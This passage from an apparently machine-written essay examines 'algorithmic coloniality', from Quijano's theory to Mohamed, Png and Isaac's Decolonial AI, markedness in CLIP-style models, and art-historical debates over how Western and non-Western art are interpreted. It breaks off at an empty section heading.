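# Algorithmic coloniality and how AI models interpret Western and non-Western art

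## Coloniality, markedness and the three kinds of model

Algorithmic coloniality refers to the ways algorithms continue patterns of power that began under colonial rule. Mohamed, Png and Isaac introduced the term in *Decolonial AI* (2020) to describe algorithms that affect how societies allocate resources, how people behave and how existing discrimination continues. Their paper was not about art, but in February 2026 Philippe Boisnard applied the term much more narrowly to how AI systems interpret artworks. He argues that these systems reduce a non-Western artwork to ethnic identity or political intention, while treating a Western artwork as universal or purely aesthetic.

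The 2020 meaning is the broad sense of the term, and the 2026 meaning is its interpretive sense. The interpretive asymmetry that Boisnard described has an ethnic part and a political part, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A model might tie every Nigerian painting to Yoruba tradition but describe Nigerian paintings as protest no more often than Dutch ones.

### Colonialism and coloniality

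Both senses borrow from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who developed the idea of coloniality in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In *Colonialidad del Poder y Clasificacion Social*, Quijano (2000) defines colonialism in the strict sense as one population controlling the political authority, productive resources and labour of another, and governing it from a different territory. Such rule is very old and need not be racist.

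By that definition colonialism is mostly over. It ended first in the Americas and then, after the Second World War, in Asia and Africa. Coloniality remains. As evidence, Quijano (2007) argues in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* that most of the people exploited today belong to the same "races" and "nations" into which the colonisers sorted the people they conquered. This sorting is central to his explanation. Colonisers invented categories such as "Indian", "black" and "white" and used them to assign work. They paid wages mainly to white workers and forced others into slavery or serfdom. Over time people came to see the categories as natural and forgot that conquest had produced them, so the categories could persist without colonial rule. Quijano calls this whole arrangement the coloniality of power.

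Walter Mignolo, an Argentine scholar at Duke University, did much to spread the idea. Mignolo (2011), in *The Darker Side of Western Modernity*, presents Quijano's scheme as control over four connected domains:

- authority, as in the Spanish viceroyalties or British government in India;
- the economy, from seized land and the slave trade to, later, foreign debt;
- gender and sexuality, where Quijano's example is a double standard: Europeans prized the united family at home, while slaveholders broke up Black families and white men had sexual access to Black and indigenous women;
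- knowledge and subjectivity, meaning what people count as knowledge and how they come to see themselves, through schools, universities, museums and the media.

The list is often repeated, but its contents vary. Quijano's 2000 essay begins with five areas, counting nature separately from labour, and ends with four. In *Coloniality*, an essay on modernity and museums, Mignolo makes knowledge a separate domain and groups gender and sexuality with subjectivity. The number of domains matters little for art, because the argument relies on knowledge in every version.

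Mohamed and colleagues, who work with this theory, warn that dividing the world into centre and periphery can reduce real lives to "West and the rest". Japan is hard to place in such a division. A Japanese woodblock print is non-Western art, but no European power colonised Japan, and Quijano counts the country among the main beneficiaries of the present order. If a model treats Japanese prints as it treats Yoruba carvings, past colonial rule cannot be the direct cause in both cases. The explanation would have to rest on a looser claim about the prestige of European culture, which Quijano does make for Asia.

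### Coloniality of knowledge

That looser claim is that European knowledge is treated as universal and all other knowledge as local. Quijano argues that modern European philosophy, with Descartes as the standard case, understood knowing as a relation between a thinking subject and the object that the subject examines. Europeans were conquering much of the world during the same centuries, and they took the role of subject for themselves. Other peoples could then be studied but could not be fellow knowers. Quijano's example is anthropology, in which Western scholars wrote about the customs of others, while studies in the opposite direction hardly existed except as parody, such as the spoof on the rituals of the "Nacirema" ("American" spelled backwards). He objects to European thought when it is used to "impose a provincialism as universalism", not because it is European.

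Mignolo (2009), in *Epistemic Disobedience, Independent Thought and De-Colonial Freedom*, makes the same complaint about academic life: "the first world has knowledge, the third world has culture". He writes that colleagues expected a scholar from Latin America to talk about Latin America, whereas a German could simply be a theorist. Sociology in Bengali or Spanish is called "local sociology". Mignolo adds that sociology in English is also local, though nobody calls it that and scholars everywhere read it.

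With "artist" in place of "scholar", this comes close to the interpretive asymmetry. Quijano also writes that Europeans confined African expression to the category of the "exotic", treating it as a motif or a source of inspiration for Western artists but not as an art of equal rank. His claim is about rank, whereas the interpretive asymmetry is about meaning, and works given equal rank can still be interpreted differently. A museum might pay a fortune for a Benin bronze and display it beside a Rodin, yet still describe the bronze as a work about Benin and the Rodin as a work about grief.

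Quijano argues largely from timing and resemblance. European rationalism took shape while Europe was colonising, and the two fit together, so he concludes that the connection was no accident. He may be right, but this argument does not identify the books, schools or catalogues that passed the habit from one generation to the next. He also holds that Eurocentrism is the outlook of everyone educated under European dominance, European or not. That is plausible, and it means that a caption from Lagos could carry the pattern as easily as one from London. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because no author's origin would count against it. Researchers who want to measure something in an AI model have therefore tended to use a simpler concept.

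### Markedness

Linguists use the word markedness for an asymmetry in naming, where one term stands for the thing itself and another for a variety of it. "Lion", the unmarked term, can mean any lion, while "lioness", the marked term, takes an extra ending and means only the female. The same pattern appears in football, where the men's tournament is the World Cup and the women's is the Women's World Cup. People can name things this way without intending a slight.

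Sociologists extended the term to groups of people. *Marked Personas* (2023), a study of stereotypes in language models, uses it to mean that speakers treat dominant groups as the default and refer to them without extra explanation, but identify everyone else by group. In art, for example, a critic might call Gerhard Richter an artist and El Anatsui an African artist. This tells the reader where Anatsui comes from, and also implies that Richter's origin does not matter.

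An origin label amounts to an interpretive asymmetry only when the origin becomes the explanation of the work. Anatsui is Ghanaian, the phrase is accurate, and some artists choose such a description for themselves. Western art also has many origin labels, such as "French Impressionism" and "Dutch still life".

Something like that step occurs when language models describe people. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had models speak as people from various groups and looked for the words that set each group apart. For non-White groups these included "heritage" and "culture", which made group membership the main thing about the person. The share of such descriptions fell consistently across models when the researchers conveyed the group through a name or framed the task as an interview. Any test on art has to account for the same sensitivity to wording.

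The results also depend heavily on what the researcher takes as the default. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) extends markedness from groups of people to cultures. Its unmarked case is an English request that names no country, and its score measures how much more a rewriting model elaborates when the request does name one. This baseline is sensible, but comparing Ghana with no named country is different from comparing Ghana with France. If a model elaborates on "a French village" as heavily as on "a Ghanaian village", both are marked and there is no asymmetry between Western and non-Western.

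### Three kinds of model

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. Such models do three different jobs, and evidence of the interpretive asymmetry would look different in each.

Matching models take an image and a text and return only a number for how well the two fit. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Google's SigLIP, from 2023, does the same job with a different training objective. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which learned to match images with text from 400 million image-text pairs (*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, 2023). To classify a picture, a researcher writes several candidate descriptions and takes the one with the highest score. *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (2022) used CLIP this way to sort computer-generated pictures. It first discarded every picture that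 scored higher for "a photo of an object" than for "a photo of a person". It then assigned a gender to the rest by comparing their scores for three more texts, one of them for uncertain cases.

The freedom to invent categories is convenient but risky. OpenAI's paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), warns that a user could give the model pictures from a department store and use it to pick out shoplifters, a task for which it may be unfit. CLIP would still return scores. Likewise, a researcher who offers only "art about ethnic identity" and "art about the human condition" will get a result for every painting, even a still life that fits neither category.

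The image models most people know are those that write about images, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all accept a photograph and answer questions about it. An encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses these and the question to produce an answer piece by piece. Researchers don't have to supply candidate descriptions, so they can use the model's own wording as evidence. However, someone has to read the answers and decide what counts as reducing a work to ethnicity.

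Image generators make pictures from text. Many, including Stable Diffusion, start from random noise and remove it gradually, using the text to guide each step. Some services add prompt revision, where a language model rewrites the user's request before the generator starts. "A painter at work" may become a paragraph of details the user never wrote. Generators do not interpret artworks. Their pictures can show what they produce by default for a person, a country or a style, but this is only indirect evidence about the interpretive asymmetry.

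These systems share parts. Early versions of Stable Diffusion process the prompt with CLIP's text encoder, and some models that write about images use an image encoder from CLIP or SigLIP. An association in a matching model can therefore also appear in models that generate images or write about them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises a finding by the computer scientists Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan that CLIP-like models associated being American with being white, and that generators steered by CLIP could lighten the skin in a starting image of a Black person when the prompt mentioned national identity.

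### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The score in a matching model comes from geometry. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text. CLIP's two encoders produce lists of the same length, several hundred numbers each, so a picture and a sentence become points in one shared space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists:

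cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

Suppose each embedding is a list of only two numbers. The text "a sculpture by an artist" has the embedding (1, 0), of length 1, and "a sculpture by an African artist" has (3, 4), of length 5. Photographs of two sculptures have the embeddings (4, 3), of length 5, and (12, 5), of length 13.

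| Photograph | "a sculpture by an artist" | "a sculpture by an African artist" |
|---|---|---|
| A: (4, 3) | 4/5 = 0.80 | (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 |
| B: (12, 5) | 12/13 ≈ 0.92 | (36 + 20)/65 ≈ 0.86 |

The marked text fits photograph A better, and the plain text fits photograph B better. The score depends only on direction, so a photograph at (8, 6) would score the same as A. In a real model the individual coordinates have no readable meaning, and even a good caption usually scores far below 1 with its own picture. Researchers therefore compare scores with one another and give little weight to any single score.

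The same comparison gives a measure of markedness. Wolfe and Caliskan, again according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, found that CLIP tends to match white and male faces with the word "person" and other faces with words for race or gender. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) measured this by counting how often "a photo of a person" scores higher than a text that also names the group. (The paper calls a high count "high markedness", although a linguist would call the group unmarked.) For white faces, the plain text scored higher in 51.15%, 54.12% and 32.58% of images in three datasets. In two of the datasets, it did so significantly less often for the other groups. The paper concludes that white is CLIP's default racial category. That is fair as a comparison between groups, but the default is a matter of degree, since it holds for only about half of the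 images of white faces in two datasets and a third in the other.

When OpenAI tested CLIP on sorting faces by matching them with written labels, it got the race right for 91.3% of non-white faces but only 58.3% of white ones. A simple classifier that OpenAI trained on CLIP's image embeddings, without using the text encoder, was right for 92.8% of non-white faces and 93.4% of white ones. The image embeddings evidently held the information for both groups, and the failure on white faces came from matching the images with words. The choice of labels may account for part of the gap, but the gap is also what one would expect if people who caption photographs seldom write "white".

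## What Mohamed, Png and Isaac proposed

When a system such as CLIP works less well for one group of people than for another, computer scientists usually call the difference bias. Mohamed and colleagues thought discussions of bias said too little about where unequal treatment comes from. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, and Png worked at the University of Oxford. They wrote largely for people who build AI systems, and hoped that knowing some colonial history would help those people foresee harm.

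They look at AI both as an object, meaning the technology itself, and as a subject, meaning the companies, governments and other institutions around it. In one of their first examples, American health systems selected patients for extra care with an algorithm that measured need by the cost of each patient's treatment. It rejected Black patients more often than white ones, including some who needed the care. An engineer who studied only the object might replace cost with a better measure of illness. Mohamed and colleagues also ask why health systems bought the tool, and point out that those systems chose their suppliers with savings in mind and gave less thought to inequality.

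### Data colonialism and the 2020 definition

The term algorithmic coloniality builds on data colonialism, the idea that companies now take data from people much as colonial powers took land. Jim Thatcher and two co-authors proposed the phrase "data colonialism" in 2016 as a metaphor, but Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias take it literally. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they argue that extracting value from data is a new seizure of resources, on a par with the original seizure of land and labour that made industrial capitalism possible. They expect the new seizure to have effects on a similar scale. It can happen to a teenager in Chicago as well as to a farmer in Kenya, though they think it does more damage where older colonial inequalities remain. Paola Ricaurte, on whom Mohamed and colleagues also draw, is more concerned with knowledge. She argues that treating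 data as the way to know the world imposes certain ways of thinking and feeling and denies that there are others.

Mohamed and colleagues then turn to what algorithms do once the data has been taken. Besides the effects on resources, behaviour and discrimination named in their definition, they want to examine how algorithms create labour markets, shift power between states and influence debates about ethics. An algorithm could do all of this without being colonial. The closest they come to a test is the phrase "sites of coloniality", which means cases of structural inequality that can be historically identified as continuations of colonialism. This test is loose, because a historian could connect many present inequalities to some empire, so a lot depends on how well each connection is argued.

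To find such cases, they borrow a model from the study of empires. A metropole, the centre of power, sets rules for a periphery, which has less power and contests those rules. According to dependency theory, the periphery's poverty and continuing reliance on the centre go back to colonial times. In AI, the metropole can be a state, but Mohamed, Png and Isaac also apply the term to technology companies, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. This use describes a real difference in power, but it is further from colonial history, since it puts a Londoner who uses Google at the periphery of a company in California.

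### Three forms and five sites

The authors sort their cases into algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

Oppression means that automated systems help to keep one social group below another. The only site Mohamed, Png and Isaac identify for it is decision systems, and their examples are facial recognition cameras on Singapore's lampposts, predictive policing in Delhi, national identity systems in India and Kenya, recruitment software that discriminated against women, and filters that mark Black and queer slang as toxic. They see these systems as continuing a history in which racism justified taking people's land and labour. The connection is fairly easy to follow for predictive policing in the United States, because the software learns from crime records that discriminatory policing helped to produce. For Singapore, they cite concerns about digital rights but don't explain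 how the cameras are connected to British rule.

Exploitation has two sites. One is ghost work, the labelling of data by people whom users of the finished product never see. Many of them work for very low pay in places with limited labour law, and in extreme cases companies have used prisoners. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the work also brings income and flexibility. They link it causally to colonial history, which affected how countries regulate labour and how well they enforce the rules, and left economic inequalities that researchers have measured. Firms can now send work wherever labour is cheap and poorly protected, so much of it goes to former colonies. Colonial history probably explains more about ghost work than about the other four sites.

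The other site of exploitation is beta-testing, the trial of unfinished software on real users. The main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used personal data to target voters. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the company tested and developed its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in American and British elections. It picked these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Mohamed and colleagues call this ethics dumping, the export of practices that would be unacceptable or illegal at home. They add that the systems turned out to have interfered in the elections and worked against social cohesion. They argue that this continues the British Empire's use of its colonies as laboratories for medicine and science. The company was British and Britain had ruled both countries,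 which helps their case.

The order of events, however, weakens the charge of beta-testing. Nigerians voted in March 2015, before Britain's referendum on the European Union in June 2016 and the American presidential election that November, so their election could have been a rehearsal for the votes that made the company notorious. Kenyans voted in August 2017, too late for a rehearsal. The dates don't affect the charge of ethics dumping, because a company can exploit weak laws abroad whether or not it later uses the product at home. But Mohamed, Png and Isaac would need more evidence of beta-testing, such as proof that methods tried in Nigeria were used in a later Western campaign, and they don't provide it.

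Weak laws might also be enough to explain the company's choice of countries, since a company that wanted few restrictions could have gone to any country that had few. The colonial explanation has to add something, perhaps about why the laws were weak or why misconduct there had so few consequences for the company. Mohamed and colleagues take up the second point when they ask why the company's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western democracies. That question seems hard to dismiss, although Western newspapers also pay little attention to elections in Thailand, which no European power colonised.

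The two remaining examples of beta-testing come from rich countries. New Zealand's government first aimed an algorithm for child welfare interventions at Māori families. Palantir, an American data company, tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval, and the testing disproportionately affected Black residents. Weak national laws can't fully explain these cases. Like Kenyans and Nigerians, Māori and Black Americans have a history of being ruled or experimented on by others. Mohamed, Png and Isaac trace this history for Black Americans from gynaecological experiments on enslaved women to the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated.

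Dispossession covers policies that concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority. On national policy, Mohamed, Png and Isaac cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented. They also describe the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows, because they did not see their interests in it. As under colonialism, a few centres still write rules for everyone. But these three former colonies had the power to refuse, and China, one of the two countries on which the paper expects poorer states to depend, was not one of the old colonial powers.

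The last site is international development, where governments and companies offer AI as a remedy for poverty or poor public services. Mohamed and colleagues object that "AI for good" projects seldom define "good", and they fear a return of the paternalism and dependency that critics found in earlier technology aid. This is the thinnest of the five cases, because they describe a general attitude and name no project that failed because of it.

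### What the authors wanted AI researchers to do

Mohamed, Png and Isaac offer three tactics, which they say are not a complete solution. The first is a critical technical practice, an idea from the computer scientist Philip Agre, who wanted engineers to question their assumptions while building. For someone working on fairness, this means asking whom a definition of fairness protects before optimising for it. The three researchers also think AI can help, and mention a study that used it to look for racial and economic disparities in medical care.

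The second tactic, reverse tutelage, is for people at the centre to learn from people at the periphery. Mohamed, Png and Isaac take the idea from histories of empire, which show colonised people changing opinion in the colonising country. Their best practical example is software that scores comments for toxicity. People affected by the software exposed its failures, and the developers documented improvements in later releases. Standard forms that describe what a dataset contains and leaves out serve the same purpose. For a collection of captioned artworks, such a form could state who wrote the captions and for which readers.

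The third tactic is to build political communities in which the people an algorithm affects can contest it or have it withdrawn. Mohamed and colleagues name Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, among the groups already doing this. They write warmly about friendship and solidarity but say much less about what such a community could do if a company ignored it.

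### How the term came to be about art

Mohamed, Png and Isaac discuss no artworks or museums, and they never compare how algorithms treat Western and non-Western works. Boisnard (2026) made the link to art six years later in *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, when he tried to explain why one of three models he tested associated African masks with political engagement. He wrote that the result fell under what Mohamed and colleagues call algorithmic coloniality, which he described as AI reproducing colonial ways of knowing. In his account, the most notable instance is the interpretive asymmetry.

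The first part of that gloss is a fair summary. Mohamed and colleagues say that coloniality shapes how people understand culture and produce knowledge, and they adopt Quijano's scheme of colonial power, which includes knowledge. They find coloniality in digital "knowledge systems" that rest on unquestioned values from the past. They also criticise universalism, arguing that what passes for universal ethics is often one dominant framework applied to everybody. They describe choosing what goes into a dataset as a form of power that AI researchers hold. These arguments provide plenty of material for extending their theory to art captions.

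The second part is Boisnard's own. A claim about whose knowledge counts does not determine how a model will interpret a mask or a still life. The 2020 paper contains neither the pairing of "ethnic or political" with "universal or purely aesthetic" nor the suggestion that this is the most notable form of algorithmic coloniality.

Extending the idea to art interpretation also changes the complaint. Mohamed and colleagues object when a dominant standard spreads everywhere, and they favour local knowledge and many coexisting views of the world. Their argument seems to imply that a description of a Yoruba mask should say more about the ceremony, the carver and the town. The complaint about art interpretation is that non-Western works already get too much of this context and too little attention as art. One can hold both views only by asking for local context for Western art too, so that a Vermeer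 is treated as a work about Delft as much as the mask is treated as a work about Yorubaland. Just removing the ethnic and political words from descriptions of African art would resolve the second complaint but make the first worse.

The two senses also rest on separate evidence. Finding that models interpret Dutch and Nigerian paintings in the same way would not mean that data labellers in former colonies were any better paid, and models might still interpret masks only in political terms even if the 2020 account of ghost work were wrong.

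### Later uses and "the West and the rest"

Other recent work has mostly used the concept in its broad sense. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) applies it to software that turns speech into text. It argues that because colonial governments ruled partly through language, software that favours colonial languages over Indigenous ones can extend that rule into digital services. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), which studies the cost of overseeing an AI model that belongs to someone else, uses the concept only to support its assumption that unequal access to models will last and that competition won't soon remove it. The study takes no position on the morality of colonialism.

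Rahman, Haque and Sultana (2024), in *'DAIEM'*, use the vocabulary more loosely. They interviewed 37 people involved in Bangladesh's informal online trade, where sellers treat Facebook's algorithm almost as a member of the sales team, and proposed a "decolonial" framework for designing such algorithms. One could describe much of the tension they found without mentioning colonialism, since it pitted sellers and local entrepreneurs who were interested in automation against buyers and investors who put more trust in people.

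*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) tests a colonial claim more directly. It examines whether YouTube pushes children in Kyrgyzstan towards Russian, as many Kyrgyz parents fear. The researchers ran automated accounts that imitated children, and assistants in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. YouTube favoured Russian even when the researchers used equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz search terms. An account that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new account. Results were similar in Bishkek, where people use both languages, and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian.

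So an American company was strengthening the language of a different empire, which a simple division between the West and everyone else would not show. When Escher and colleagues repeated the audit in Algeria, they didn't find an equivalent pattern with French. YouTube most often recommended recitations from the Quran, and the researchers declined to interpret this without knowing more about local concerns. The history of colonial rule was a good guide to the platform's behaviour in only one of the two countries.

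Mohamed and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. Besides warning about "West and the rest", they caution against grand historical narratives of injustice and against speaking for the oppressed. They propose combining decolonial theory with economic analysis, literary criticism and other approaches. Halpern gives similar advice in *Uneven development*, a commentary on data colonialism. She accepts that colonial patterns persist in data systems but wants scholars to trace them through particular colonies and archives instead of comparing platforms with empires in general. The Kyrgyz study comes close to doing that. But if each case needs its own history, "algorithmic coloniality" is a name for many separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

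Couldry and Mejias defend the broader version. Some critics told them that data collection can't be colonial because it lacks colonialism's brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" would be a more accurate name. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial methods always varied. They see the core of colonialism as the belief that a few people are entitled to claim the world's resources, and they find the same belief in the technology industry. They accept that violence plays a smaller role now and that the new system has two centres, China and the West. Their reply answers the objection but makes the concept harder to test. If violence, foreign territory and European rule are all optional, it's unclear what would keep a large and unequal data business from counting as colonial.

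### What would decolonising mean?

Another objection concerns the remedy, decolonisation itself. In *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, Tuck and Yang (2012) insist that decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land and life. They were writing about education in settler states such as the United States, where the colonisers stayed. They saw teachers and academics announce that they were decolonising a curriculum without any land being returned. They call such habits "moves to innocence" because they relieve guilt without requiring people to give up much. Other examples are calling every kind of oppression colonisation and treating a change of mind as the whole task.

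Much of the 2020 paper is open to this charge. Mohamed and colleagues start from a definition of decolonisation that includes the restoration of land, but say they are concerned with its structural side, meaning institutions, language and thought. They write of "digital territories". They ask engineers to reflect, listen and form alliances, but none of these tactics returns land. Similarly, a museum can rewrite the label on a Benin bronze without returning it.

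There are two good replies to this objection. First, the term "coloniality" describes a problem, so one can say that a colonial pattern persists without claiming that a better dataset would decolonise anything. Second, Tuck and Yang themselves write that decolonisation will take different shapes in different places. They direct their demand for land at settler states. In Ghana or India, where the colonisers' government has left, decolonisation must concern something else, and control over knowledge or technology is a reasonable candidate. The objection does rule out using "decolonise" to mean only "improve".

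Rachel Adams, a researcher writing from South Africa, has asked whether anyone can decolonise AI at all. Research ICT Africa's *Decolonising AI* (2022), the outline of one of her talks, connects the demand to decolonise AI with the "debris" that European empires left behind and with present injustice in the AI industry. Adams argues that AI ethics can itself be a colonial way of reasoning, and that AI continues old practices of dividing people by race. If she is right, an AI company might become more ethical without becoming less colonial. This matters for Mohamed, Png and Isaac's paper because two of the three are from DeepMind, and the first tactic they propose is for AI researchers to change how they work. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, thinks decolonisation is possible but very demanding, since it requires abolishing the political, ecological and epistemic borders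 that AI development creates or reinforces.

In defence of Mohamed and colleagues, their third tactic extends beyond the laboratory to organisations that can oppose a system from outside. They also never promise that their tactics would solve the whole problem. A partial improvement may still be worth having, and someone whom an algorithm has wrongly denied medical care has good reason not to wait until borders are abolished.

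### Culture, agency and knowledge

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò attacks the extension of decolonisation to culture, which is where the interpretive sense belongs. Hull (2023), in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*, reports that Táíwò regards the prevailing negative view of colonialism as justified. In *Against decolonisation*, Táíwò accepts the word for the struggle to escape direct political and economic control, but rejects it for literature, language, philosophy and much else. According to the review essay *Against Decolonization*, he objects that cultural decolonisation would have formerly colonised people give up everything with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past".

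His reason is that it treats modern ideas as colonial property and Africans as people who could only have received them. In an interview, Times Higher Education's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, he says that Christian missions led by Africans who had returned from abroad brought modernity to West Africa in the early nineteenth century, and that colonial rule then "subverted" it. On this view, a Lagos painter who takes up oil portraits has made an artistic choice, and a critic who sees only imperial influence in the painting overlooks that choice.

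That objection is close to Boisnard's. Both men could object to a description that treats every African work as a statement about colonialism. Táíwò would add that decolonial scholars write such descriptions too. If he is right, some of the political language that models use about African art may come from writers who meant to defend that art.

The 2020 paper asks for much less than Táíwò fears, which is the best answer to his criticism. Mohamed and colleagues describe three views of decolonisation. One rejects imitation of the West in all aspects of life, and Táíwò's criticism fits it well. Another keeps existing knowledge and adds to it, and the third examines whose interests science serves. Their own tactics mostly follow these last two. They also say that colonialism was never only imposition, and they credit colonised people with changing their rulers' views. Still, nearly all their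 examples show people in poorer countries having things done to them, which is the emphasis Táíwò dislikes.

Densua Mumford, who teaches international relations at Leiden University, finds the concept of data colonialism useful but thinks Couldry and Mejias say too little about knowledge. For Quijano, coloniality began with Europe's belief that it alone could see the world objectively, whereas Couldry and Mejias write mainly about the extraction of resources. Mumford argues that a reader could accept everything they say about extraction and conclude that a stronger privacy law would fix it. Couldry and Mejias do quote Quijano on how one people's view of the world came to pass for universal reason, and they say that big-data rhetoric also presents a particular view as universal. But they use this mostly to explain how companies justify taking data.

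The criticism applies less to Mohamed and colleagues, who chose the word "coloniality" and discuss knowledge at length. It still applies partly, because their formal definition mentions resources, behaviour and discrimination but not knowledge. The interpretive sense takes its name from that definition but is closer to Quijano on this point.

### What "colonial" explains that "biased" does not

A biased system departs from some standard, such as equal accuracy for all groups, and an unequal outcome involves a gap between groups. Calling the bias or gap "colonial" is a claim about what caused it, so the term can be wrong even when the bias or gap is real.

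*Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) uses Canada to show what the claim can add. An algorithm might stop an employer from rejecting Indigenous applicants because of their ethnicity. That would be an improvement, but job discrimination is a fairly small part of what keeps Indigenous and non-Indigenous Canadians unequal. The common cause is settler colonialism, which a perfectly unbiased hiring system would leave in place. Calling the problem colonial changes what one would do next, because it directs attention away from the employer's software.

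The same standard is useful for the other cases. In ghost work, colonial history helps explain why labour protection is weak where companies look for cheap labellers. In Kyrgyzstan, a recommendation system that merely favours the larger language might produce the same results, but Soviet rule explains why that language is Russian and why Kyrgyz children understand it. Calling Singapore's cameras "colonial" has so far explained nothing more than calling them "intrusive" would.

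A colonial explanation of how models interpret art should predict differences that a general preference for Western culture would not. Ireland is a useful test case because its art is Western and the country was under British rule. If colonial history makes models interpret art politically, they should do so more often with Irish paintings than with comparable Dutch ones. If they treat Irish and Dutch paintings alike, and Nigerian and Japanese works alike, then they are distinguishing Western from non-Western art, whatever the origin of that distinction. Even if models did interpret Irish paintings politically more often, the reason could be that Irish painters painted political subjects more often. To rule that out, a researcher would have to compare works with similar subjects and also look at what people had written about them before any model was trained on that writing.

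## How art writing came to treat Western work as universal

Critics, curators and collectors asked different questions about Western and non-Western art long before anyone trained AI models on their writing. Most of the evidence that they interpreted non-Western art in ethnic terms comes from arguments in the 1980s over African, Oceanic and Native American objects. The tendency to interpret it in political terms has a separate history, and the best-known argument about it took place in literary criticism.

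### Artists without names

In *Primitive Art in Civilized Places* (1989), the American anthropologist Sally Price questioned several beliefs that Western viewers held about "primitive" art, including the belief that its makers were anonymous. She also made her argument about anonymity in *Magiciens de la Terre* (1989), a special issue of the British art journal Third Text. She writes that Western art historians deal with named people and with movements that follow one another in time, except when work comes from outside what they consider the world's great traditions. They imagine the maker of such work as a nameless person who represents a whole community and follows old customs without much thought. This exception doesn't cover all non-Western art, since museums credit Hokusai by name as readily as they do Rembrandt.

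Price asks to whom these makers were anonymous. She cites two scholars of Igbo sculpture in Nigeria, who report that people knew the artists well in the areas where they lived. The names were usually lost when the objects passed to Western dealers and collectors, who kept track of previous owners instead. Some buyers preferred the artists to be anonymous. A Paris dealer told Price, "If the artist isn't anonymous, then the art isn't primitive."

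Treating Aboriginal art as anonymous could cost an artist money. In 1963 a collector bought a bark painting by Malangi, an Aboriginal artist from Arnhem Land in northern Australia. The designers of the new Australian currency saw photographs of Malangi's work and put one of his paintings on the dollar note without crediting or paying him. The head of the central bank later explained that everyone had taken the painting for the work of "some traditional Aboriginal artist, long since dead". The government paid Malangi and gave him a medal after a journalist and a schoolteacher recognised the painting as his.

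Price accepts that Western works are signed more often, which explains some of the gap. But scholars also put far more effort into attributing Western works. One researcher spent three decades on the origin of a single goblet, the "Cellini cup". When Bill Holm gave similar attention to masks from Canada's north-west coast, he could describe the career of one Kwakiutl carver, Willie Seaweed. Price has weaker evidence that most collectors and students of this art still held the old attitude, because she relies on quotations and conversations rather than a count.

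Omitting an artist's name affects how people interpret the work as well as who gets credit for it. If a label gives just "Yoruba, wood", the reader can explain the work only in terms of the Yoruba as a group.

Museums have since changed, at least in their vocabulary. Messina (2016), in *Picasso copia gli africani*, looks back at Price's book and finds that some of its argument is widely accepted and some needs scaling back. She adds that people now avoid the phrase "primitive art" and have used a series of euphemisms instead, including "ethnic art".

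### Art and artifact

The historian James Clifford argued that the questions people ask about an object depend on where it ends up. In *On Collecting Art and Culture* (1988), he argues that since about 1900 Western institutions have sorted non-Western objects into cultural artifacts, which serve as evidence about a people, and works of art, which people admire for their beauty. An ethnographic museum may put a mask beside spoons, bowls and spears from the same group and explain the ritual in which people wore it. An art museum shows a sculpture as the creation of one person, such as Rodin or Barbara Hepworth, and treats its place in everyday life as irrelevant.

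Clifford then adds a second distinction, between what collectors consider authentic and what they do not. This gives four zones:

| | Art | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Masterpieces in art museums and the art market | Artifacts, crafts and folklore in ethnographic museums |
| Inauthentic | Fakes, inventions and "ready-mades" such as Duchamp's urinal | Tourist art, commodities and curios |

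Objects move between zones. A carved figure becomes art when a gallery displays it for its form, and an old Coke bottle becomes a collectible artifact. Western masterpieces can also move towards culture when museums place them in historical context, as they do with non-Western work. When France transferred its Impressionist paintings to the Musée d'Orsay, the new museum showed them as part of a historical period, alongside industrial technology and some bad art.

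Clifford's best example of unequal treatment is Haitian painting. When it entered the art market, buyers valued it as the work of Haitians, with overtones of voodoo and magic. Collectors later came to prize particular painters, but the association with Haiti remained. Clifford writes that Picasso, by contrast, "is not in any essential way valued as a 'Spanish artist'". This goes further than Price's argument, because critics could still treat the Haitian painters mainly as Haitians even though they had names and buyers. Clifford admits that his diagram forces things into categories, and he offers no measurements. The diagram is most useful as a reminder that the interpretation of an object can depend on where it is displayed.

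### Living artists and "ethnic arts"

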